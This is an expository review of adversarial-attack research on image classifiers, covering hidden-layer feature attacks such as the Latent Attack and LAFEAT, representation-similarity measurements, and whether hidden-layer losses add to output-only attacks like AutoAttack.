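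Unreachable features might also explain the rise near the end of the network, although Kumari and colleagues didn't test this. In a wide residual network of the usual size for CIFAR-10, averaging over the image leaves 640 features before the logits, fewer than the 3,072 numbers in the image, so there may be fewer unreachable directions in which to edit the features. Only one linear layer follows, and its output can't change as abruptly in response to a strange combination of features as the output of a stack of nonlinear layers can.

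The experiment shows that the later layers are sensitive to edits of their input, but this doesn't by itself mean that the model fails. To tell the two apart, one would have to check, for each successful edit, whether some allowed image comes close to producing it. Kumari and colleagues search for such images in their Latent Attack, but they count every successful edit in their layer-by-layer accuracies, whether or not an allowed image comes close to producing it.

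### The local Lipschitz measurement

Kumari and colleagues also estimated how steeply each part of the network responds to small changes. Their measure is a local version of the Lipschitz constant. For each image x, it is the largest value of

$$\frac{\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

over small changes δ. They approximated this maximum by adding noise to the image, and averaged the values over the test set. For a sub-network they did the same with noise on its input features. Adversarial training lowered the value for the whole network compared with ordinary training, but the sub-networks showed no such pattern. Kumari and colleagues take this as further evidence that the sub-networks are vulnerable.

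If the whole network has become less sensitive and its later part has not, this could also mean that the early layers now pass on smaller changes. But the measurement can't support either reading very well, because rescaling a hidden layer changes the later part's Lipschitz value without changing the network's answers. There is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to share a feature scale, so differences in scale could easily hide a real pattern or create a false one.

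The estimate may also fall well below the true local maximum, because random noise rarely points in the worst direction. As with the feature attack, the resulting features may be impossible for any image to produce.

### How adversarial images disturb the layers

The studies below run altered images through the network and record the resulting features, so every feature they measure comes from an image. None of the studies compares these features with features that no image can produce.

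Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, divided the size of the change at each layer by the size of the original features:

$$E_l(x_p, x) = \frac{\|f_l(x_p)-f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

Here f_l(x) stands for the features at layer l and x_p for the altered image. The measurement is an average over 30 adversarial images, with each colour value changed by at most 16 steps, on an Inception v3 network that had no adversarial training. By the top layer, the relative change was much larger for adversarial images than for images with Gaussian noise. This is a reason to distrust Lipschitz estimates based on random noise.

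Their denoisers, networks that try to clean up an image before classification, make a more useful comparison. One denoiser learned to restore the original pixels. At the 16-step budget it cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, yet accuracy went from 14.4% to 13.8%. The small error that remained grew from layer to layer until it was nearly as large as the disturbance from the untreated adversarial images. Another denoiser learned to restore the logits. Its images were further from the originals in pixels than the adversarial images were, but the disturbance at the final layer was close to that of random noise, and accuracy was 69.2%. The disturbance near the end of the network thus predicted the answers far better than the disturbance at the input. (These accuracies do not measure robustness against an informed attacker, because the attacks ignored the denoisers.)

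Adversarial disturbance is also visible in the features. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compares feature maps from the middle of an ordinary ResNet-50 for clean and adversarial images, including a digital clock that the network misclassified as a space heater. Activity was mostly on meaningful parts of the clean images, but it also appeared in irrelevant regions of the adversarial ones. Xie and colleagues concede that this noise is easy to see but difficult to measure, and that noise levels are hard to compare between models because retraining with an added block tends to change the size of all the features. We therefore can't use their pictures to determine which layers or networks are more fragile.

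Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, counted something instead. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a layer's features as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. They then counted the patterns active in a ResNet-18 for 100,000 images of each kind:

| Place in the network | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD |
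|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

Gorton and Lewis attribute the vulnerability to superposition, in which a layer represents more patterns than it has dimensions, so the patterns' directions must overlap. Suppose 50 patterns each overlap a target pattern by 0.1. Raising each of the 50 by 0.2 then raises the target by 1, and an attacker can repeat this at the next layer. The jump in the autoencoder's pattern count under PGD at the last stage fits this account. The one-step attack fits less well, since it barely changes the count there and one-step attacks also fool many undefended networks. The autoencoder may also use more patterns simply because the features are unfamiliar. Gorton and Lewis could not vary the amount of superposition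 in a real network, so they could not test whether it causes the vulnerability there.

### Similarity in adversarially trained networks

For the LAFEAT claim, defended networks matter more than undefended ones. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, compared both, using a measure called centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Put the features of n clean images in a matrix X, with one row per image, and the features of their adversarial versions in Y. After subtracting the mean of each column,

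$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is 1 when the images have the same arrangement in both sets of features, up to rotation and uniform scaling, and close to 0 when the arrangements are unrelated.

In ordinary networks, the similarity between clean and adversarial features was high in the early layers, up to about a third of the network on two ImageNet subsets, and fell to nearly zero by the final layer. In adversarially trained networks, it stayed high until about the last ten layers. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reports the same contrast in networks trained with other learning schemes and links robustness especially to similarity near the end of the network.

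Cianfarani and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.6% of clean images correctly but only 44.2% under attack, even though CKA showed little change in most of its layers. Either the damage happens late, or CKA misses small changes that later layers amplify, so the measurements don't establish that the hidden layers of such networks are stable.

CKA can miss changes that matter. Suppose a layer has one feature, equal to 1 for airplanes and −1 for ships, and the network classifies images by its sign. An attack that lowers the feature by 2 on every image gives −1 for airplanes and −3 for ships. The network now misclassifies every airplane, but CKA subtracts the feature's mean, which removes the shift, so the CKA between the original and attacked features is exactly 1. Cianfarani and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that CKA can be insensitive to parts of the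 features that matter for accuracy. They argue that this doesn't affect their use of it, and report similar findings with other measures.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) also checked several measures, but in comparisons between different networks. The link between robustness and similarity mostly held. However, under the measures that compare the overall arrangement of images, features were more similar for images on which the networks disagreed than for images on which they agreed, so similar features do not guarantee similar answers.

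The choice of measure can reverse a result. Cianfarani and colleagues found that distant layers of a robust network resemble each other more than those of an ordinary one. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) used a variant of CKA that picks up smaller-scale structure and found that adversarial training made the layers of a ResNet-50 differ more from each other.

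Studies also disagree about the early layers. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, associate susceptibility with early feature extraction, mainly because of experiments in which they retrained parts of networks. They report that adversarial images produce early-layer outputs that differ statistically from those for clean images and that later layers cannot classify consistently. This is compatible with a high CKA, because a small early change can be statistically detectable and barely alter the overall arrangement of the images, yet still be enough for later layers to amplify into an error.

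### Vision transformers

Most of these measurements come from convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a vector. It also adds an extra vector, the class token, which it uses for the final answer. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025), Islam, Chacko and colleagues followed these vectors through the 12 layers of an undefended transformer. They made 500 altered images, each designed to match the internal representation of an unrelated target image.

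In layers 0 to 2, the class tokens of the original and altered images pointed in almost the same direction. They drifted apart in layers 3 to 8, and in layers 9 to 11 their similarity fell sharply while the altered image's similarity to the target rose. The attack's objective is to match the target's representation, which partly explains the result in the last layers. Islam and colleagues also measured what share of the most important 2% of units for the altered image were not in the top 2% for the original. This share peaked at 60–70% in the later layers, then dropped sharply in the final layer.

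That last drop looks a little like the recovery that Kumari and colleagues saw near the end of their networks, but the two experiments measure different things. Islam and colleagues counted which units matter for real altered images and did not edit the features. Their attack searched for a small perturbation without a fixed limit such as 8/255 per colour value, so the features it produced may not be reachable under such a limit.

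*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) used CKA to compare the standard version of CLIP, a transformer that matches images with text, with two adversarially fine-tuned versions. The first block of the robust versions had little similarity to any layer of the standard one. The paper concludes that robustness comes largely from the early layers and that later layers add little. The comparison shows that adversarial fine-tuning changed the early layers, but not that this change makes the model robust. It also did not test unreachable features.

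*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) deals with common perturbations such as blur, not worst-case changes within a perturbation budget, so it is less relevant than its title suggests. After fine-tuning on common perturbations, the models tended to arrive at the correct class at an earlier layer, but the improvement did not transfer to other families of perturbation. Because nobody searched for the worst allowed image, the results describe only a few of the features an attacker could reach.

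### Real images that fool one layer

The most direct evidence on whether fooling a hidden layer also fools the output comes from attacks that change the image to fool a classifier (a "head") attached to one hidden layer. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) reports this experiment on a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, with linear heads for CIFAR-10 at its layers. Attacks on five layers, from the first to the last, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, mainly fooled heads at or near the targeted layer. Images designed to fool the middle layers did not fool the early or late ones.

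All the features here are reachable, so these are real cases in which a head is fooled but the final output is correct, as in the two-pixel example. In the illustration by Yu and colleagues, by contrast, fooling a head on layer 17 also made the final outputs wrong. Whether fooling a head also makes the final output wrong may depend on the network, the layer and how the heads are trained.

Conversely, images designed to fool the late layers did so, but simple linear readouts at the early and middle layers still classified most of them correctly.

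## Attacks that go through hidden layers to change the output

Several attacks target a hidden layer to change the network's output. They alter only the image, not the network, and they succeed only if the final classification is wrong.

### Imitating another photograph

One way to attack a layer is to make its features match those of a different picture. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) credits Tatu and colleagues with an early version for SIFT, a hand-designed description of an image's local structure. By adding noise, they could give any two images nearly identical SIFT descriptions. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, did the same to the hidden layers of neural networks. Given a source photograph x_s, a guide photograph x_g and a layer h, they look for

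$$\min_x\; \|h(x)-h(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x-x_s\|_\infty < \delta.$$

If the source shows a car and the guide shows a dog, the result still looks like the car to a person, but its features at that layer nearly match the dog's. The objective contains no class label. Sabour and colleagues usually set δ to 10 steps on the 0-255 scale, slightly more than the usual 8 on CIFAR-10, and allowed more for layers near the input.

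The experiments mainly used CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network. For each of 100 random pairs of photographs, the attack altered one photograph, the source, so that its features at FC7, the last hidden layer, matched those of the other, the guide. CaffeNet never gave the altered image the source's class, and in 95 cases it gave the guide's class. The other networks tested gave the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases.

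The output followed FC7 closely, as expected when only one linear layer comes after it. By the margin rule, the guide's class must win once the features are close enough to the guide's. These figures are therefore weak evidence about whether an error in the middle of a network would survive the later layers. Sabour and colleagues also attacked earlier layers, and reconstructed pictures from the features at several depths to see what they contained. Reconstructions from layers before the targeted one still resembled the source. In almost all cases the features began to resemble the guide's at the targeted layer, though for the third convolutional layer the reconstruction was a mixture of both photographs.

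Sabour and colleagues measured the imitation by dividing the distance from the altered image's features to the guide's by the original distance between source and guide. A ratio of 0 would be a perfect match. They repeated the measurement on a CaffeNet with random (orthonormal) weights, which had never seen an image:

| Layer | Weights | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolution | trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
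| Second convolution | random | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| FC7 | trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| FC7 | random | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

At FC7, the attack worked about equally well on trained and untrained networks. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the network's structure may be a significant cause of its success. A network with random weights doesn't give useful answers in the first place, so we can't judge how robust the output is only from how easily an attacker can change a layer's features.

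An attack aimed only at a wrong label can succeed while changing the hidden features much less than feature matching does. Of the FC7 units active for either the source or the altered image, 12% were active for both under feature matching and 39% under the label attack. At the first convolutional layer, the shares were 78% and 94%. The features from feature matching also looked typical of natural images near the guide, while those from the label attack did not.

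Ordinary attacks still move the features towards the wrong class. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that the features of most adversarial images were closer to those of real images of the target class than the two classes' features were to each other on average. This is compatible with Sabour and colleagues' finding, because features can move closer to a class without becoming typical of it.

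Feature matching sometimes failed. For some small images and handwritten digits, Sabour and colleagues had to raise the perturbation limit δ until traces of the guide image became visible. On a CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, matching the hidden layer FC7 often failed, although matching the logits worked. None of these experiments used an adversarially trained network.

### The Latent Attack

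Kumari and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks. Their Latent Attack doesn't need a second photograph. It starts with an edit η to the features of one layer that makes the rest of the network answer wrongly, then searches for a change μ to the image that comes close to producing the edited features:

$$\mu^* = \arg\min_{\mu}\; \big|\,h(x+\mu) - (h(x)+\eta)\,\big|$$

The search for μ also takes small gradient steps and clips the image back into the budget. The attack then computes a new edit from the altered image's features and repeats both searches. Repetition can help because an edit that the layer can only partly reproduce may still move the image to a better starting point for the next edit. It does not help when the closest available image to the edit is the original, as in the one-pixel network.

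This table gives the accuracy that remained under each attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Dataset | Latent Attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.78% | 92.52% (100 steps) |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.46% | 47.41% (10 steps) |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.87% | 23.01% (10 steps) |

On CIFAR-10, PGD fooled the network on five more images in 10,000 than the Latent Attack did. The Latent Attack did better on the other two datasets, but clearly only on MNIST. Its scores come from the best layer for each dataset, which slightly overstates its strength. Ten-step PGD is also a weak baseline. After two more epochs of ordinary adversarial training, Kumari and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47.12% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD and 46.19% under 100 steps. That drop of 0.93 percentage points is larger than the difference between the two attacks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

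The Latent Attack worked best from the first of the tested layers on MNIST and CIFAR-100, and from the second on CIFAR-10, even though direct edits to the features generally did more damage deeper in the network, until the recovery near the end. This is likely because the first layers have done little processing, so an image can reproduce an edit to their features fairly well, while many harmful edits to deeper features can't be produced by any image. Kumari and colleagues did not test this explanation, for example by reporting how closely the altered images' features matched the edited ones at each layer.

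### Attacking one block and testing the whole model

Yu and colleagues avoid unreachable targets by never editing the features. Before building LAFEAT, they tried a simpler attack that they call LPGD. It runs PGD on the image, but replaces the loss on the network's output with the loss of an auxiliary head:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\leq\varepsilon}\; L\big(a_l(h_l(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

Here a_l is the head that Yu and colleagues trained on the features of block l. The blocks are residual blocks, groups of layers whose input the network adds to their output. The attack does not use any layer after block l. After the attack, they remove the head, give the altered image to the unchanged network and record its prediction.

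*LAFEAT* ran 100 steps of this attack on seven CIFAR-10 defences that it says had reported high robustness to PGD. In the main comparison of attacks, six of them kept between 59.93% and 79.83% accuracy under 100-step PGD. The seventh, prototype conformity loss, kept only 19.42%, so it was not very robust to PGD.

Yu and colleagues plotted the output's accuracy after attacks on each of the last seven blocks, with ordinary PGD on the output for comparison. They report that, to their surprise, images made by attacking an early block were highly transferable to the final output, and that the defences could "fail spectacularly" against attacks on their features alone. These attacks changed the final output, so a disturbance at a hidden block can carry through to the output of a defended network.

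It is less clear why this attack worked where PGD had failed. The blocks may have been fragile, and the defences may have hidden this from an attacker who measured only the output. Alternatively, the defences may have made the output's gradients hard to follow (gradient masking), while a newly trained head provided better ones. Yu and colleagues trained the heads in the ordinary way, without special methods that might spoil their gradients. A useful control would be to replace the network's final linear layer with a new one trained on the same features, then attack that with PGD. If the attack succeeded, the advantage would come from having a fresh classifier, not from moving the attack to an earlier block.

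AutoAttack, which targeted only the output, left all seven defences with less than 41% accuracy, so attacking the hidden blocks was not necessary to show that PGD had overstated their robustness. The experiment is also limited because Yu and colleagues did not report the single-block attack for stronger defences, such as standard adversarial training. If a network has adversarial images almost everywhere, an image that disturbs a block has a good chance of fooling the output too.

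A defence that changes only the last step is an obvious target for attacks on hidden-layer features. OpenMax, for example, replaces the usual conversion of logits into probabilities and can reject unfamiliar inputs. It makes a network less vulnerable to traditional attacks, but attacks that work directly on deep features can be just as effective as they are without it.

### How LAFEAT works

LAFEAT combines a head's loss with the output's, so the attack still directly optimizes for changing the final answer. In its most general form, the method gives every layer a head and a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and searches for the combination that produces the strongest attack. That search takes too much computation, so Yu and colleagues use one hidden block at a time alongside the output.

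The attacker first trains a head for each block on the training images. The heads add at most 0.008% to the computation. To choose a block, the attacker can try each one, giving equal weight to its head and the model's output. For most defences, the second-to-last residual block was the best choice, so Yu and colleagues say the attacker can skip this search. Prototype conformity loss was an exception, where the sixth block from the end gave the fastest attack.

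At each step, LAFEAT runs the current image through the network and obtains two sets of logits, z_o from the output and z_l from the head. For each set it computes the gap σ, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. A positive gap means that the answer is still correct. It then forms the mixture

$$z = \beta\,\frac{z_o}{\sigma_o} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{z_l}{\sigma_l}$$

and moves the image in the direction that raises the cross-entropy of z. A β of 1 uses only the output and a β of 0 uses only the head. (This is the convention in the paper's pseudocode. In its plot of different weights, β is the weight on the head.)

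For a problem with three classes, suppose the first is correct, the output's logits are (4, 2, 1) and the head's are (3, 2.5, 0). The output's gap is 2 and the head's is 0.5. Dividing by the gaps gives (2, 1, 0.5) and (6, 5, 0), and with β = 0.5 the mixture is

$$0.5\,(2,\,1,\,0.5) + 0.5\,(6,\,5,\,0) = (4,\,3,\,0.25).$$

The division avoids the vanishing gradients that can make PGD fail. With output logits of (40, 20, 10), the network assigns the correct class a probability within about two billionths of 1. Dividing by the gap of 20 gives (2, 1, 0.5) again and lowers that probability to about 0.63. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* (2023) finds that the relative size of rounding errors in the gradient depends directly on the gap between the two largest logits. This part of LAFEAT doesn't involve hidden layers, and an output-only attack could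 use it too.

The attack has to treat the gap as a constant when calculating the gradient. Otherwise the scaled lead over the nearest rival would equal 1 whatever the logits were, so the attack could not reduce it.

The division also changes how much weight the attack gives each classifier. In the example, β is 0.5, which alone would weight them equally, but the gradient reaches the output's logits with a factor of 0.5/2 = 0.25 and the head's with a factor of 0.5/0.5 = 1. The head's logits get four times the weight because the head is closer to a mistake, and their share grows as the head's gap shrinks towards zero.

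The attack therefore has to drop the head once it gives a wrong answer. Suppose the head's logits become (2, 2.5, 0), with a gap of −0.5. Dividing by the gap turns them into (−4, −5, 0), which puts the correct class back above its nearest rival and reverses the gradient, so the attack would start pushing the head back toward the correct answer. LAFEAT avoids this by setting β to 1 for that step, which leaves only the output's loss. If the head is correct again at a later step, its loss is included again. Yu and colleagues give a simpler reason for the rule, which is that the attack reaches its real objective faster.

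LAFEAT stops as soon as the network's output is wrong, so it can only drop the head when the head is wrong and the output is still right. If every error at the head also made the output wrong, LAFEAT would never drop the head.

LAFEAT updates the image differently from standard PGD in two ways. First, the step size starts at twice the budget and falls steadily to nearly zero. With a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, the first step is 16/255, enough to move a colour value across its whole allowed range, and the step halfway through is 8/255. Second, LAFEAT uses momentum, adding three quarters of the move given by the new gradient to one quarter of the previous move. It then clips the image back into the budget.

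The attacker then repeats the procedure with different values of β, starting from 0.5, on the images that the model still classifies correctly. Yu and colleagues found that the best β depended on the defence. The strongest versions of LAFEAT also run a targeted attack on each remaining image for every wrong class, which adds nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10. The hidden layer, the scaled loss, the shrinking steps and the repeated attempts all contribute to LAFEAT's success, so one can't tell from its score alone how much each contributes.

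The same three researchers later published a successor, *LAFIT* (2024), subtitled "Efficient and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Defenses With Latent Features". It still uses latent features, but the subtitle presents them as a way to evaluate defences. This fits the claim about measurement better than the claim that a network's robustness comes from its hidden layers.

### When an error reaches the output

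The direction of a feature shift matters at earlier layers as well as at the last one. For a small shift Δ at layer *l*, the correct class's lead at the output changes by approximately

$$\nabla m(z)\cdot\Delta,$$

where m(z) is that lead as a function of the layer's features z, and the gradient ∇m contains the output's sensitivity to each feature. A head has its own sensitivities, which come from its weights. An attack on the head looks for shifts that reduce the head's lead, and the output suffers to the extent that the same shifts reduce m.

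For example, suppose a layer has two features. The output and the head both have a lead of 1, and their sensitivities to the two features are (2, 0.5) for the output and (0.5, 2) for the head. If an allowed image can lower either feature by 0.6 but not both, the best attack on the head lowers the second. The head's lead falls to −0.2, but the output's lead is still 0.7, so the later layers still produce the correct class. An attack on the output would lower the first feature and succeed. If an image could lower both features by 0.6, both leads would fall to −0.5, and the attack on the head would also change the output's classification.

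The approximation can fail for larger shifts because the later layers are nonlinear. Suppose the next layer computes max(0, z − 5) from a feature z that starts at 3. Lowering z to 1 has no effect, since the result is 0 in both cases. Raising z to 7 changes the result from 0 to 2, but the approximation predicts no change because the gradient at z = 3 is zero.

These mechanisms may explain why experiments with heads disagree. In the ResNet-152 experiment from *Ensemble everything everywhere*, images that fooled heads on middle layers did not fool heads on late layers. Yu and colleagues found that attacks on single blocks often did fool the output. They attacked the last seven blocks, and their networks had been trained on the same classes as the heads. The ResNet-152 had been trained on ImageNet, and only its heads had been trained on CIFAR-10. A head and an output that learned the same task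 from the same images are probably sensitive to more similar changes. But the two experiments also used different networks and defences, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause of the disagreement.

The choice of the penultimate block also fits this account. Few layers follow it, so they have less opportunity to correct an error, and a head at that point is likely to resemble the network's own final classifier. The block is therefore a good target, but LAFEAT's success is weaker evidence about hidden layers in general, because much of the attack's advantage may come from targeting a second, slightly different version of the output.

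### Features that fool a second network

Other attacks use the hidden layers of one network to fool a second network whose parameters the attacker doesn't know. An image that exploits peculiarities of the first network's output layer may not affect the second, so these attacks disturb the middle layers in the hope that the effect is less specific to one network.

Huang and colleagues' intermediate level attack, from 2019, starts with an image x′ from an ordinary attack and then changes it further to enlarge the disturbance at a chosen layer h. In its simplest form it looks for an allowed image x″ that maximises

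$$\big(h(x'')-h(x)\big)\cdot\big(h(x')-h(x)\big).$$

The product increases as the features move further in the direction that the first attack found. If that attack shifted two features by (3, 4), a new shift of (6, 8) gives a product of 50, while an equally long shift of (−8, 6) gives 0. The layers after h influence the direction through the first attack, but the second stage does not use them.

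Other versions choose the direction differently. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* describes an attack that pushes the statistics of the latent features away from those of the original class and towards those of a target class. This extends Sabour and colleagues' method from a single guide photograph to a whole class. Another attack, on networks with batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of each layer's features), changes the angle of the features. It needs neither a label nor any layer after the chosen one. Some recent transfer attacks instead search the latent space of a pretrained image generator.

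Sabour and colleagues provide some evidence on how well feature displacement transfers between networks. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the images made on one network, but they usually did not assign them the guide's class. The 54% is hard to interpret without their error rate on the unaltered photographs, since networks of that period made many mistakes on ImageNet anyway.

Kumari and colleagues report that, among adversarially trained networks, adversarial images transferred only about 1% better from a network whose hidden layers they had trained to resist edits than from one with ordinary adversarial training. So training the hidden layers to resist edits didn't make the images produced with that network less effective against other networks.

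If an image altered to disturb one network's hidden features also fools a second network, the effect is not specific to the first network's output layer. The result doesn't show which layers of the second network are weak, because the altered image passes through all of them and any could cause the wrong answer.

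## How much hidden layers add to output-only attacks

If a reliable test of a defence has to use its hidden layers, LAFEAT should find many adversarial images that a good output-only attack misses. Yu and colleagues ran LAFEAT on 24 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for CIFAR-100, and listed its scores next to AutoAttack's published scores for the same networks.

### How far each attack lowered the claimed accuracy

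The table shows the accuracy of four of the CIFAR-10 defences as claimed by their developers, under AutoAttack, and under the strongest version of LAFEAT. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the outputs for an image and for its adversarial version. Feature scattering makes its training images by pushing features away from their original values. Stylized adversarial defence uses another neural network to generate the attacks for training. Manifold regularization adds a penalty meant to smooth the loss around each image.

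| Defence | Claimed | AutoAttack | Strongest LAFEAT | AutoAttack's share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 52.94% | 96.0% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 35.94% | 97.2% |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.09% | 96.6% |
| Manifold regularization | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.21% | 98.5% |

AutoAttack, which has no loss on any hidden layer, accounts for at least 96% of the fall from the claimed accuracy in all four cases. For manifold regularization, for example, it accounts for 76.33 of the 77.47 percentage points. Its share is between 93% and 99% for 17 of the other 20 networks. For the remaining three, the claimed accuracy was already equal to the AutoAttack score.

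LAFEAT beat AutoAttack on every network. On the 12 CIFAR-10 networks that kept more than 43% accuracy, the strongest version of LAFEAT left accuracy 0.10 to 0.22 points lower than AutoAttack did. On the other eight, the difference ranged from 0.25 points to 2.33, the latter on stylized adversarial defence. Most of the extra accuracy loss was therefore in defences that AutoAttack had already shown to be far weaker than their developers claimed.

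These percentages depend on putting AutoAttack first, so that every image both attacks can break counts toward AutoAttack. If LAFEAT went first, AutoAttack would add nothing. The split measures how much LAFEAT adds once AutoAttack has run, which is what matters for deciding whether a good test needs to use hidden layers. It doesn't measure how much an attack on hidden layers could achieve alone, and the single-block attacks on the last seven blocks suggest that this can be a lot.

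The same results look better for LAFEAT if we count only the images that survived AutoAttack. The network with manifold regularization still classified 135 of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack, and LAFEAT made it misclassify at least 114 of those (84%). But a defence with 1.35% accuracy has already failed by any reasonable standard.

Yu and colleagues say that LAFEAT matched the best score on a public leaderboard for attacks on the TRADES network, which suggests that another attack had already done as well.

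### What else differs between the two attacks

Even the small remaining gap may not come from the hidden layers. LAFEAT also differs from AutoAttack in its scaled loss and shrinking step size, and its strongest versions add targeted attacks. An attack on the logits alone could use all three.

The strongest version of LAFEAT can also use more computation than AutoAttack, with up to 100,000 forward passes per image on CIFAR-10 compared with 8,300. It runs one untargeted and nine targeted attacks, each of which tries 10 weightings of the hidden layer against the output and takes up to 1,000 steps per weighting.

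The extra computation matters very little, however. A smaller version with 100 steps and six weightings needs at most 6,000 passes, fewer than AutoAttack, and it still beat AutoAttack on all 24 networks. Going from 6,000 passes to 100,000 never lowered the accuracy by more than another 0.10 points. LAFEAT's advantage must therefore come from the loss, the steps, the targets or the hidden layer.

Yu and colleagues separated these effects by switching the hidden layer off and leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. On a wide residual network with standard adversarial training, PGD with 100 steps left 47.06% accuracy. An untargeted LAFEAT attack left 41.21% without the hidden layer and 41.05% with it. The hidden layer contributed 0.16 points, or 16 images in 10,000, while the other changes contributed 5.85 points. On a second network, with adversarial training for the hidden layers as well,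 the hidden layer's contribution was 24 images. Yu and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so we can't tell how much these small differences would vary between runs.

A larger experiment in the same paper seems to support the opposite conclusion. Yu and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four tactics (the hidden layer, the scaled loss, the shrinking steps and the multiple targets) on 14 defences. They report that, whichever of the other tactics an attack already used, adding the hidden layer lowered the average accuracy more than adding any of the remaining ones.

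The choice of defences probably explains much of the disagreement. Seven of the 14 had reported high robustness to PGD but later did badly under AutoAttack. On such a network, a head may help mainly by replacing masked gradients, and one or two such cases can change the average over 14 defences a lot. Gradient masking is less of a problem in networks with standard adversarial training, so there is less for a head to improve.

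With only the hidden layer added, PGD beat AutoAttack on 4 of the 14 defences. With the other three tactics and no hidden layer, it was an output-only attack and won on 9. Adding the hidden layer to those three tactics won the remaining five. Wins are counted regardless of size, so some may be by a tenth of a point.

Yu and colleagues also claim that output-only attacks may overestimate the robustness of compressed networks. They tested networks compressed with HYDRA, which sets a share of a network's weights to zero while trying to preserve its robustness. Without compression, LAFEAT lowered the reported accuracy from 57.2% to 53.94%. With 99% of the weights at zero, the fall was somewhat larger, from 47.3% to 42.73%. But the reported figures came from PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, and LAFEAT differs from PGD in its loss and step sizes as well as in its use of a hidden layer. Running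 AutoAttack on the same compressed networks would show whether output-only attacks in general overestimate their robustness or only PGD does.

### The case for LAFEAT

The best argument for LAFEAT is its speed. An attack that reaches the same upper bound in a tenth of the time is useful to anyone who has to test many networks. Yu and colleagues also point out that, without faster attacks, a defence might rely on the attacker running out of computing time.

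The LAFEAT paper compares an untargeted version of its attack with the AutoAttack component that uses the logit-ratio loss, which the paper calls the most effective component against most of the defences. The component ran for 100 steps with 10 restarts, or up to 1,000 steps per image. LAFEAT overtook the component's final result after 15 steps on TRADES, 25 on a network trained with additional unlabelled images, 4 on a defence based on neural level sets, and 160 on prototype conformity loss.

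These savings are large, but the comparison again changes several things at once. A first step of twice the budget moves the image much further than a small one, and the scaled loss keeps the gradient usable. Both could speed up the attack even without a hidden layer. Yu and colleagues' claim that latent features provide the faster convergence is plausible, but they do not show the same curves with the hidden layer switched off, so its effect is not well isolated.

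The attacker needs labelled images to train the heads, but Yu and colleagues saw little difference between training them on the original training set and training them on the images they meant to attack. So an attacker with a few thousand labelled photographs could probably use LAFEAT without access to the training data.

Yu, Xu and colleagues later wrote, in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), that strategies such as AutoAttack and LAFEAT often bring substantial computational overhead. Yu also led the work on LAFEAT. This statement and the earlier, more positive one can both be true, since a head adds very little computation to each step, while a search over weightings and target classes multiplies the number of steps.

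### Gradient masking and the failure of PGD

Yu and colleagues built LAFEAT after seeing several defences hold up well against PGD. In their 2021 paper, they speculate that PGD failed partly because of its "model-holistic nature", meaning that it uses only the model's output. The rival explanation is gradient masking, in which adversarial images still exist but PGD fails to find them, so the defence looks more robust than it is.

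If PGD failed because it doesn't use the hidden layers, other attacks that don't use them should fail too. But if it failed because of masking, an output-only attack with a different objective should succeed wherever its own gradients are still informative.

FAB, the component of AutoAttack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, is a good test because, like PGD, it uses only the network's output. Of the seven defences that had reported high robustness to PGD and later did badly under AutoAttack, six kept between about 60% and 80% accuracy when Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on them. FAB alone left each of those six 18 to 60 points lower than PGD did. Accuracy was 79.83% under PGD and 40.98% under FAB for neural level sets, and 78.68% and 19.14% for stylized adversarial defence. On TRADES, where PGD works reasonably well, the two attacks differed by only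 1.5 points. Because FAB broke most of what PGD had missed without using hidden layers, PGD's failure on these six can't be mainly due to its not using them.

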